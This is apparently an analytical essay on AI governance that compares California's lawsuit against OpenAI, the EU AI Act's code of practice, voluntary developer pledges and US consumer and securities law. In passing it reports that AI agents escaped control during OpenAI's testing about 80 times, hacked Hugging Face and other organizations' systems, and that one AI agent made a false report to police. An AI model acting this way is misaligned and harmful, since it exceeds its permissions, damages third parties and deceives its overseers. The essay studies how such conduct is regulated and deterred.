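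The state bases two legal claims on these facts. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. OpenAI had told customers and the public that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, which Bonta alleges was misleading. Under this law, a practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, so the state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone.

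The second claim is public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms a whole community, such as polluting a river. Under California's Civil Code of 1872, a public nuisance must affect a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that unsafe testing endangers everyone with an internet-connected computer, and that this danger outweighs the social value of testing that way. OpenAI will presumably answer that developers learn to make dangerous models safe by testing them. The state's argument allows for that, because it objects only to unsafe testing.

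Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If each of the 80 losses of control counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. But the total depends on what the court treats as a violation. In a case about misleading statements, it may count the people misled, and a million of them would bring the maximum to $2.5 billion per defendant.

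These are allegations, and no court has ruled on any of them.

### Whether SB 53 is part of the case

The complaint's title page lists the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance section of the Civil Code, so the state brings neither claim directly under SB 53. The state requests a penalty of $2,500, not $1 million.

SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, because the "unlawful" part of the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff treat a violation of almost any other law as unfair competition. However, Bonta does not cite SB 53 in the complaint's introduction or in the opening summary of the press release on the suit, the California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes the claim as alleging "unfair" or "fraudulent" practices. The reported allegation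 of unauthorized access to other people's systems might support an "unlawful" claim, but the state could base that claim on California's separate laws against hacking rather than SB 53.

The introduction comes closest to SB 53 when it alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If those policies were in OpenAI's published framework, this would describe an SB 53 violation almost word for word. Bonta instead uses the allegation as evidence that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading. An internal policy that was not in the framework could support that argument, but not a claim under SB 53.

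The older laws have practical advantages for the state. Under both, the Attorney General can obtain an order changing how a developer tests its models, while SB 53 lets him collect only a penalty. Under the older laws, he also does not have to prove that OpenAI's conduct met SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk or a critical safety incident. SB 53 covers only conduct since January 2026, while Bonta's account of OpenAI's warnings and assurances goes back nearly a decade.

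States without a frontier AI statute can also use general laws. Alabama's attorney general, for example, opened an investigation into OpenAI and Sam Altman under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

Private parties can also sue under California's Unfair Competition Law if they have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. Four days before Bonta sued, four advocacy organizations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They cite the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, including an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police. The organizations could not have sued for penalties under SB 53, but they can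 try the older law, though they may struggle to show that the developers' conduct cost them money.

The older laws give developers little guidance. The nuisance section doesn't specify how isolated a test environment must be or how many people should watch it. A judge will decide whether OpenAI's precautions were good enough only after the attack, possibly years later. In Shavell's terms, this is closer to liability than to regulation, even though the plaintiff is the state. This approach avoids the problem of victims who never sue, because the state sues in their place.

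### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. This is partly fair, since Bonta has sued only OpenAI, though he said in September that he was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. But even if other labs have the same problem, OpenAI's precautions may still have been inadequate, and the shared problem may even help the state show that the danger was foreseeable.

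Pusateri also said that since July OpenAI has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organizations its agents had affected, and strengthened safeguards across its research systems, according to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). These steps are more relevant to whether a court order is still necessary than to whether OpenAI misled people before the attack.

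Bonta and OpenAI disagree about whether the company cooperated with the investigation. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI denies stonewalling. It told Myrow (*California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026) that it had briefed the Attorney General's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack.

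The case had not progressed in court by November 23. The only later development was that Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter, which The News International covered in *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### How SB 53 performs on the five oversight tasks

SB 53 leaves standard-setting almost entirely to the developer. It lists the subjects that a developer's framework must cover, including outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risk that a model will get around oversight during internal use, but a developer can satisfy the list with strong or weak commitments. This lets standards change as quickly as the models do, but the public has to trust each company to set strict enough standards for itself.

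The law does better at obtaining information, most of which nobody outside the companies had a legal right to see before. Its main gap is the definition of a critical safety incident. A developer could lose control of its agents dozens of times and owe the state no report if nobody was hurt and no model deceived it in a way serious enough to count. California learned of the 80 losses of control because the Attorney General was investigating a famous attack. If developers had to report serious near misses, as airlines do, the state would have learned of such events earlier. The summaries of internal risk assessments might fill part of the gap, but the developer decides what to assess and can propose its own schedule.

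Verification is weaker still, because SB 53 creates no inspectors and requires no audit. An employee may come forward, and the Attorney General can use his existing subpoena powers, but the dispute with OpenAI suggests that using them can be slow. His office also needs people who can understand the answers. According to Jenner & Block, it announced plans in 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". The lawsuit may be a better way to check OpenAI's account than anything in SB 53. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller record of what happened. If the parties settle first, much of that record may never become public.

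The fine is too small to deter a large developer unless a court finds a great many violations. Being sued by the state probably harms such a company more than the fine does, through legal fees, lost management time and damage to its reputation.

SB 53 gives nobody outside the company the fifth power, to decide whether work may continue. The developer's framework must explain how it reviews its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company, but the developer makes the decision. After the attack, a coalition of state attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter demanding that it stop the tests that had led to the attack until it could show that it could run them safely. OpenAI could legally ignore the letter. Bonta is now asking a judge for binding orders, but he asked four months after the attack. An order would apply only to OpenAI, although Myrow thinks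 it could serve as a warning to its rivals.

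## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, states the duties of developers of the most capable models in a few general lines. A separate code of practice, which independent experts drafted with companies, governments and civil society groups, describes in detail how developers can meet those duties. Developers can refuse to sign the code, but they must obey the Act. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to fine developers that violate it.

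### What the Act requires

Every developer of a general-purpose model sold in the EU has to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train the model. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a risk specific to the most advanced capabilities that could do widespread damage, for example to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI) explains that the Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk.

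*Article 55*, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, gives developers of these models four duties: evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. Evaluations must reflect "the state of the art", security must be "adequate", and incident reports must arrive "without undue delay". A developer that read only Article 55 would not know whether it needed an outside tester or how many days it had to report a cyberattack.

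### How experts and companies wrote the code

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting of the code. More than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society, copyright holders and national governments joined the process, which began in July 2024, according to the Commission's *Q&A on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The experts held three rounds of consultation and received over 1,600 written submissions. The code was due in May 2025 but appeared on July 10, about three weeks before the Act's duties for these models took effect.

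Two of the code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all developers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the third chapter along with a statement by the chapter's chairs, who assumed while drafting that it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

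| Duty in the Act | What the chapter adds |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | Include open-ended testing that looks for unexpected behavior; use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Define measurable risk levels, add a safety margin, and proceed only if the risk is acceptable |
| Report serious incidents | Send a first report within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm |
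| Keep the model secure | Plan for attackers comparable to ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million, and for insiders, including the company's own AI models |

Suppose Developer A signs the chapter and is training a model that is good at finding software flaws. It has to examine at least four risks: loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; manipulation of large populations or powerful people; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For cyberattacks, A defines levels of capability, including at least one the model has not reached, and describes the protections each level needs. A also estimates when one of its models will exceed the highest level they have reached so far.

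A then tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm could be. If the risk is unacceptable, A has to reduce it and repeat the assessment before continuing development, release or use. By the release date, A sends the AI Office a report that explains why the risk is acceptable and what would change that conclusion. The office may let a company that acts in good faith and provides an interim version send the full report up to 15 business days late.

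Under the code, the developer decides what counts as acceptable risk and can release a model without the AI Office approving its report. California's SB 53 also leaves the release decision with the developer. But the code requires the developer to give the office its reasoning without redactions, except those required by national security law, so officials can challenge a weak argument.

The code is also clearer than SB 53 about an event like the attack on Hugging Face, because it covers a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI, which signed the code, linked the attack to its agents on July 20, so its first report to the AI Office was due by July 25.

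### What a signature changes

A developer that signs the code can use it to demonstrate that it complies with the Act, and the Commission then concentrates on checking whether the developer follows the code. This is weaker than the legal presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A signatory that follows the code has good evidence that it obeys the Act, but the Commission may still disagree.

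The Commission can fine a developer for breaching the Act or obstructing its supervision, but not solely for breaking a commitment in the code. If A signed the code and skipped an outside evaluation, it would lose its easiest way to prove compliance, but the Commission would still have to find that A had breached Article 55. Under SB 53, by contrast, breaking a published framework is itself a violation.

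A developer that does not sign the code of practice must show compliance with the AI Act by "other adequate means". The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests a gap analysis, in which the company compares its own measures with those in the code, so a company that does not sign will probably still have to explain its measures in relation to the code. The Commission also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because officials will know less about how they work.

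### Who signed and who refused

By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

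OpenAI saw the code as a workable way to meet European rules and expand in the region, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Before Microsoft signed, its president, Brad Smith, said the company wanted to be supportive and welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with industry. Mistral and other European companies had asked the EU to delay the Act for two years. The Commission declined, and Mistral signed the code.

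Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). He also argued that the code would slow AI development in Europe and hurt European companies. Meta's refusal has limited effect because the company must still meet the Act's obligations for any model it places on the EU market.

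### The Commission's powers

The Act's duties for new models began in August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not fine anyone for breaching them. The Commission also promised to treat the code's signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet implemented every commitment. Models already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

The European Commission can now require a developer to hand over documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, it can demand access to the model and evaluate it. *Article 93*, in the Commission's online edition of the Act, lets it ask a developer to comply with the general duties, such as documentation. It can also ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Where necessary and appropriate, it can ask a developer to restrict,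 withdraw or recall a model.

The Act calls these "requests", but a developer that ignores one can be fined. *Article 101*, in the same European Commission edition, sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A developer that gives misleading answers or refuses access to its model faces the same maximum, so hiding a breach in these ways could bring as large a fine as the breach itself.

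The Commission can fine a developer only if it finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and it must first give the developer a chance to respond. When it sets the fine, it also has to consider any commitments the developer made under the code. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

If a developer in talks with the AI Office offers to reduce a systemic risk, Article 93 also lets the Commission make that commitment binding and close the matter. This could be much faster than proving a breach, and the developer would know exactly what it had to do.

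### What the Commission had done by December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, about three weeks after its powers began, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as August 29 and describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office.

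Other reports give 30 as the total for both sets. The Commission has not named the recipients, so it is hard to tell how many companies had to answer questions about safety. According to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), a spokesman said the Commission was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' intrusions into other organizations' systems.

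In October, the Commission was still reviewing the replies, some of them from Chinese companies. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out that a request does not mean the Commission has found a breach. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined a developer under these rules or ordered a model off the market.

The Commission has also been preparing to rely less on what companies tell it. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support this work and opened a channel for whistleblowers. Companies that build products on another developer's model can also file a complaint if they think that developer has broken the Act. These companies may notice problems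 that officials would miss.

This is a modest but unsurprising record for four months. The Hugging Face attack happened three weeks before the Commission's powers began, and a fine requires evidence that can survive review by the Court of Justice. The Commission has at least asked many developers for information at once, while California's attorney general has concentrated on one company after a public disaster.

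### Did companies weaken the code?

Companies helped write rules they would later have to follow, so it is reasonable to suspect that they softened those rules. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, and the final version has 10. The third draft also contained no key performance indicators, which measure how well a company is meeting its commitments, and said not to expect any in the final code.

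The lower number of commitments proves little, because the drafters could have merged some without weakening them. There is more reason to suspect weakening in the final text, which lets developers set their own risk levels and requires them to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks in every case.

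However, independent experts led the drafting, and companies were only some of the participants. The final chapter still includes commitments for developers to use outside evaluators and to stop if a risk is unacceptable, which companies writing alone might well have left out. The chairs acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", so some weak provisions may reflect the limits of the Act rather than lobbying. The code probably lost some force in negotiation, but the change in the number of commitments cannot show how much, or who was responsible.

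### Does the code go beyond the Act?

Kaplan, by contrast, objects that the code asks for things that the EU's legislature never voted for. The Commission replies that the code "does not impose obligations" and only helps companies meet the ones they already have. This is formally right, since the Commission cannot fine Meta for refusing to sign.

The reply is less convincing in practice, because the Commission uses the code as a benchmark for companies that reject it. Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators or a five-day deadline. If Meta tested a model thoroughly with its own staff, the Commission might still treat the lack of outside evaluation as a gap. Meta could answer that the Act requires evaluation but does not say who must do it, and the Court of Justice might have to decide.

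Whether the Act covers development before release may also be disputed, because its text gives some support to both readings. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, but the code covers risks throughout development. Supporters of the code can point to Article 55, which requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development". The question matters most for models that developers use internally.

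The legislature chose this arrangement in Article 55, which expressly allows developers to rely on codes of practice. That is a good answer to the complaint that experts filled in the details, but it does not justify a detail that contradicts the Act. The objection would be stronger if the Commission used its power to approve a code through an implementing act, a binding measure that gives the code "general validity" across the EU. So far, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have only assessed this code as adequate.

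### When the technology changes

Parts of the code can adapt without being rewritten. Developers have to use evaluation methods that are at least state of the art, so a test that was good enough in 2025 may not be in 2027. They also have to review their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if a serious incident or a new capability casts doubt on them. The AI Office can issue guidance in the meantime.

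Changing the commitments themselves is slower. The AI Office must review the code at least every two years and can propose updates earlier. Signatories then receive an invitation to sign the new text. A company can decline a stricter version, and it can withdraw from the code at any time, although it would then have to show compliance by other means. The chairs wanted the Commission to allow emergency updates that could take effect immediately in very rare cases. Immediate effect would be difficult to combine with asking companies to sign every update.

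The experts who wrote the code cannot revise it on their own and cannot change the Act's definitions at all. The chairs warned in July 2025 that hundreds of models might pass the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years, far more than the frontier models they had in mind. They asked the Commission to update the threshold or consider measures other than computing power. They also wanted the AI Office to expand its safety unit to 100 people and to have a separate team follow developments at the frontier.

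Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said in October 2026 that the Act could keep up, citing its coverage of a model's whole life cycle and the advice of a scientific panel of 60 experts. The code, however, may be temporary, because Article 55 lets developers rely on it only until a harmonised standard is published. A company that followed such a standard would be presumed to comply, while following the code gives no such presumption.

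## Public pledges by developers, from 2023 to the White House accord of 2026

Governments began collecting safety pledges from AI developers before they had many rules to enforce. Leading companies made pledges to the White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and at the White House again in September 2026. A court would probably not enforce any of these pledges as a contract, but a company that breaks one can still face legal action if the pledge misled customers or investors.

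### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the first commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September. Apple followed in July 2024, when the White House (2024) called the commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation".

The companies promised to test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, to share information about risks, to protect unreleased model weights, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, to research risks to society, and to apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

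The July text covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, such as GPT-4, so a company could meet its pledge without testing any model it was then selling. The September text applied to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one, so it also covered new models from companies behind the frontier. Both texts were meant to last until regulation on the same subjects took effect.

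Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 signatories had done by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company limits access to model weights to the staff who need it. Two of the researchers independently answered every question for every company, using only what the companies had published. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

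The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80%. Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%, although it had signed only five months before the cutoff. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 scored zero. The paper's abstract gives the average for this commitment as 17%, but its results section gives 22.9%. The lower figure must be right, because with 11 zeros and no company above two out of three, the average could not exceed 20.8%.

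A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so some companies may have protected their weights well without saying so. Secrecy is easier to defend for security measures than for most of the other commitments. But only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, and the White House created no way to check the rest. For most of the promises, the public therefore cannot tell whether a company that published nothing kept its word.

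The high scores are also hard to interpret. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which is good safety practice but also advertises the models. The average for labeling AI-generated audio and images was 92.2%, partly because companies with no audio or image models received full marks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave a federal institute access to their models.

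The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Wang and colleagues also found that the first seven signatories did better than the companies that joined later, and suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments more closely. If so, many of them might have scored well without signing. The study measures whether companies' conduct matched the pledges, so it cannot show that the pledges changed their conduct. To make future commitments easier to assess, the researchers recommend more precise wording and a public report from each company six months after signing.

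### The promise to stop, made in Seoul

None of the 2023 commitments required a company to stop work on a dangerous model. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, however, 16 companies agreed to set thresholds for unacceptable risk and to halt models they could not build or deploy safely, as ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* reported. SecurityWeek's *AI Companies Make Fresh Safety Promise at Seoul Summit* lists Google, Meta and OpenAI among the signatories.

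Each company sets its own threshold. Suppose a developer promises to stop if a model gives "meaningful help" to someone building a biological weapon. The developer designs the test, runs it, and decides whether the help was meaningful. If it was, the developer also decides whether its safeguards are good enough to continue anyway. It could continue at any of these points without clearly breaking its promise, even if most outside experts would have stopped.

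Critics had raised the general problem months earlier, after the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in England. In an open letter, a group of participants called for "enforceable regulatory mandates, not self-regulatory or voluntary measures". According to Fortune (2024), they also objected to the companies' large role in shaping the regulation of their own industry.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

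Anthropic had already made a stricter promise on its own. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023 sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level required its own safeguards against theft and misuse. If its models' capabilities outpaced these safeguards, the company would pause training or delay release until the safeguards caught up. The policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing ahead recklessly.

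The policy had some effect without causing a pause. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models had, because it could not rule out that the model knew enough about dangerous weapons to reach the policy's next level.

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy separates the safeguards that Anthropic will adopt whatever its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. It also introduces regular risk reports and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", a list of goals against which the company will publicly grade itself.

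Anthropic's main reason was competition. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that stopped could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. The company also said that the science of testing was less clear than it had hoped, so it was often hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had not made rules that would also bind its rivals.

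Chris Painter of METR, an evaluation organisation, told TIME that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Transformer, an AI policy publication, took a broader view in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

Anthropic's argument about competition is strong if a pause by one company does nothing to slow the others. In the repeated game described earlier, a promise to keep testing whatever a rival does would give that rival no reason to stop skipping tests. But the new condition fails in a close race. If A and B each promise to pause only when they have a large lead, neither will pause when they are level, which is probably when the temptation to skip safeguards is greatest. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has such a lead.

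The episode shows that a pledge does little to bind a company willing to withdraw it openly. Customers, employees and researchers who had trusted Anthropic because of the promise could complain, but none had a contract that kept the old text in force. California's SB 53 does not prevent such a change either, because it allows a developer to weaken its own framework.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

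On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, and neither did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Microsoft and Amazon had both signed a pledge in 2023.

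The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the text. It describes four "layers of controls and audits" for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behavior during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes any problems
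- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the teams and auditors and makes sure that someone fixes the problems they find

Two of these layers respond to a weakness of the 2023 commitments, which had no mechanism for checking compliance. But the auditor and the internal team report to the company's directors, and the quoted text does not require anyone to publish the findings. It also sets no minimum standard for the controls. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that companies could "define what counts as safety", according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026).

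The accord sets no penalty for breaking it. Eastland (2026) points out in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that it mostly lists what companies "should" do. When asked whether the accord was binding, Trump said "I think it's morally binding", Common Dreams reported in *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster".

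Near the end, after describing the controls and audits, the signatories make a firmer statement that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. Given that commitment, a company that never hired an auditor would find it hard to defend itself by pointing to the word "should".

AI Central, a commentary blog, dismisses the accord because every signatory already has safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight, and because several of the companies had spent September asking for binding federal rules. It suggests that they want a future law to copy their existing arrangements, which smaller competitors would have to pay to build. The accord says that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. Such a law would help the signatories commercially, but it would also give the public something to enforce, and its cost to smaller companies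 would depend on whom it covered.

The claim that the companies already did all this is hard to confirm. When Wang and colleagues searched the companies' publications, for example, only Anthropic's mentioned a program for detecting threats from its own staff. Their evidence ends in 2024. The companies may have improved since then, and if so, an external audit would be a cheap way to prove it.

### The deadlines set in December

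The accord had no dates until December 3, when members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies. The White House announced milestones afterwards (CNA, 2026).

| Part of the accord | What the companies will do | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process for putting them in place | December 31, 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | January 31, 2027 |
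| Internal team | Form it | December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire one to monitor model safety | December 31, 2026 |
| Board committee | "Aim to" hold a meeting to review compliance | January 31, 2027 |

These milestones improve on the 2023 commitments because they are easier to check. A journalist can ask each company on January 1 to name its auditor. But a company could meet every deadline with a lenient auditor, a small team and low minimum standards. The White House also announced no consequence for missing a date, and the companies promised only to try to have the board committee in place.

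### When a broken pledge is deceptive

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the American agency that protects consumers and competition. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive practices in commerce. Under its 1983 policy, the agency must show that a company made a statement, left something out or did something likely to mislead, that it would mislead consumers acting reasonably, and that the point was material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money.

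The exact wording of a pledge therefore matters a great deal. Suppose Developer A has no outside auditor and publishes one of these sentences:

- "Companies should work with an independent auditor." This is advice and makes no claim about A.
- "We are committed to working with an independent auditor." This is a claim about A's intentions. It is deceptive if A had no such plan when it made the statement, or dropped the plan and kept repeating the sentence.
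- "An independent auditor checks our safety controls." This is a claim of fact, and it is false.

The third sentence would be by far the easiest for the FTC to challenge. The accord contains versions of the first and second. To challenge the second, the agency would need evidence of A's intentions, such as budgets or internal messages, because a company that honestly planned to hire an auditor and failed did not necessarily deceive anyone.

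A could also argue that a statement signed at the White House was a contribution to public policy, not a claim about a product. That defense would weaken if A repeated the promise on its website or in a sales pitch to hospitals. A hospital choosing a model to handle patient records would probably care whether an independent party had checked the model, which would help the FTC show that the claim was material.

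The FTC has long brought cases over broken promises about privacy. In 2001, an employee of the drug company Eli Lilly accidentally revealed the email addresses of 669 people who had signed up for messages related to the antidepressant Prozac. The FTC alleged that Eli Lilly's promise to protect subscribers' privacy was deceptive because the company had not taken suitable steps to keep it. Eli Lilly settled and agreed to set up a security program. An AI developer that promises secure testing but runs careless tests could face a similar argument.

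Such a case usually ends in an order that bars certain conduct and often requires the company to take specific steps, which can include regular outside assessments for 20 years. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement under section 5, but the penalty for violating an order can be more than $50,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing failure counts separately. If an order required A to hire an auditor and A did so 100 days late, the maximum penalty would be a little over $5 million.

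Penalties for breaking an order can be much larger when many people are affected. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 after the FTC accused it of breaking privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over alleged violations of that order. But the penalty came seven years after the order, and a frontier developer may release dozens of models in that time.

Compensation is harder to obtain. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the agency could not recover money for consumers through its power to seek injunctions. It can still do so more slowly, after obtaining an order, if a reasonable person would have known that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Consumers cannot sue under section 5 themselves and have to rely on state laws such as California's, which the state's attorney general is already using against OpenAI.

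This law punishes companies for saying one thing and doing another, so a developer can protect itself by promising less. Anthropic took less legal risk by dropping its pause promise than it would have by keeping the promise and quietly ignoring it. The FTC could have acted against a secret breach, but it would have little basis for acting against an announced change that applies only to the future. For the same reason, company lawyers may prefer "should" to "will" in the next accord.

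### Promises to investors

Securities law forbids false statements to people who buy and sell shares. It also covers private share sales, but a public company has many more investors who may sue, and it must publish much more about its risks. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Nvidia were already public companies when their leaders signed the accord.

An investor who sues under the main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, must prove that the company made a materially false or misleading statement knowingly or with extreme recklessness. She must also show that she relied on the statement when she traded and that the falsehood caused her loss. If the shares trade in an efficient market, courts presume that she relied on the price, which reflected the false statement, so she doesn't need to have read the safety policy. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the securities laws,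 can sue without proving that anyone relied on the statement or lost money.

The rules are stricter for the document a company files when it offers shares to the public. If that document contains a materially false statement, the company can be liable even for an honest mistake. Suppose A sells 100 million shares at $50 and states in the filing that an outside auditor tests every model. A newspaper then reveals that no auditor has done so, and the price falls to $40. Investors who bought in the offering and still hold their shares could claim up to $10 a share, or $1 billion in total, which is a thousand times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. A could reduce that amount by showing that part of the fall had another cause.

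The SEC can sue a company over a promise made outside its financial filings. It sued SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had broken into, partly over a statement about security on the company's website. In 2024, a federal judge dismissed most of the case but let the claim about that statement proceed. He found that the SEC had plausibly alleged that the company's practices fell far short of what it had told the public. The agency dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent.

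Courts often dismiss claims based on vague statements, such as "we take safety seriously", because no reasonable investor would rely on them. Much of what developers promised in 2023 is similarly vague. A pledge to hire an auditor by a fixed date is specific enough that a court could find it false.

Investors also sue over their own losses, which may have little to do with the danger to the public. If A secretly skips a test, releases its model early and earns more, its share price may rise. Shareholders would have a reason to sue only after the breach became public and the price fell. The compensation would go to them, not to people hurt by the model.

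### The FTC's investigation

On September 30, the day after the accord, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. According to AI Central, the inquiry had been under way for weeks and concerned what the companies disclosed and how they contained their models. It followed a series of incidents in which AI agents got into other organizations' systems. The agency planned to demand documents and compel testimony from executives at Anthropic and OpenAI. It also wanted evidence from METR, which had examined several of the incidents.

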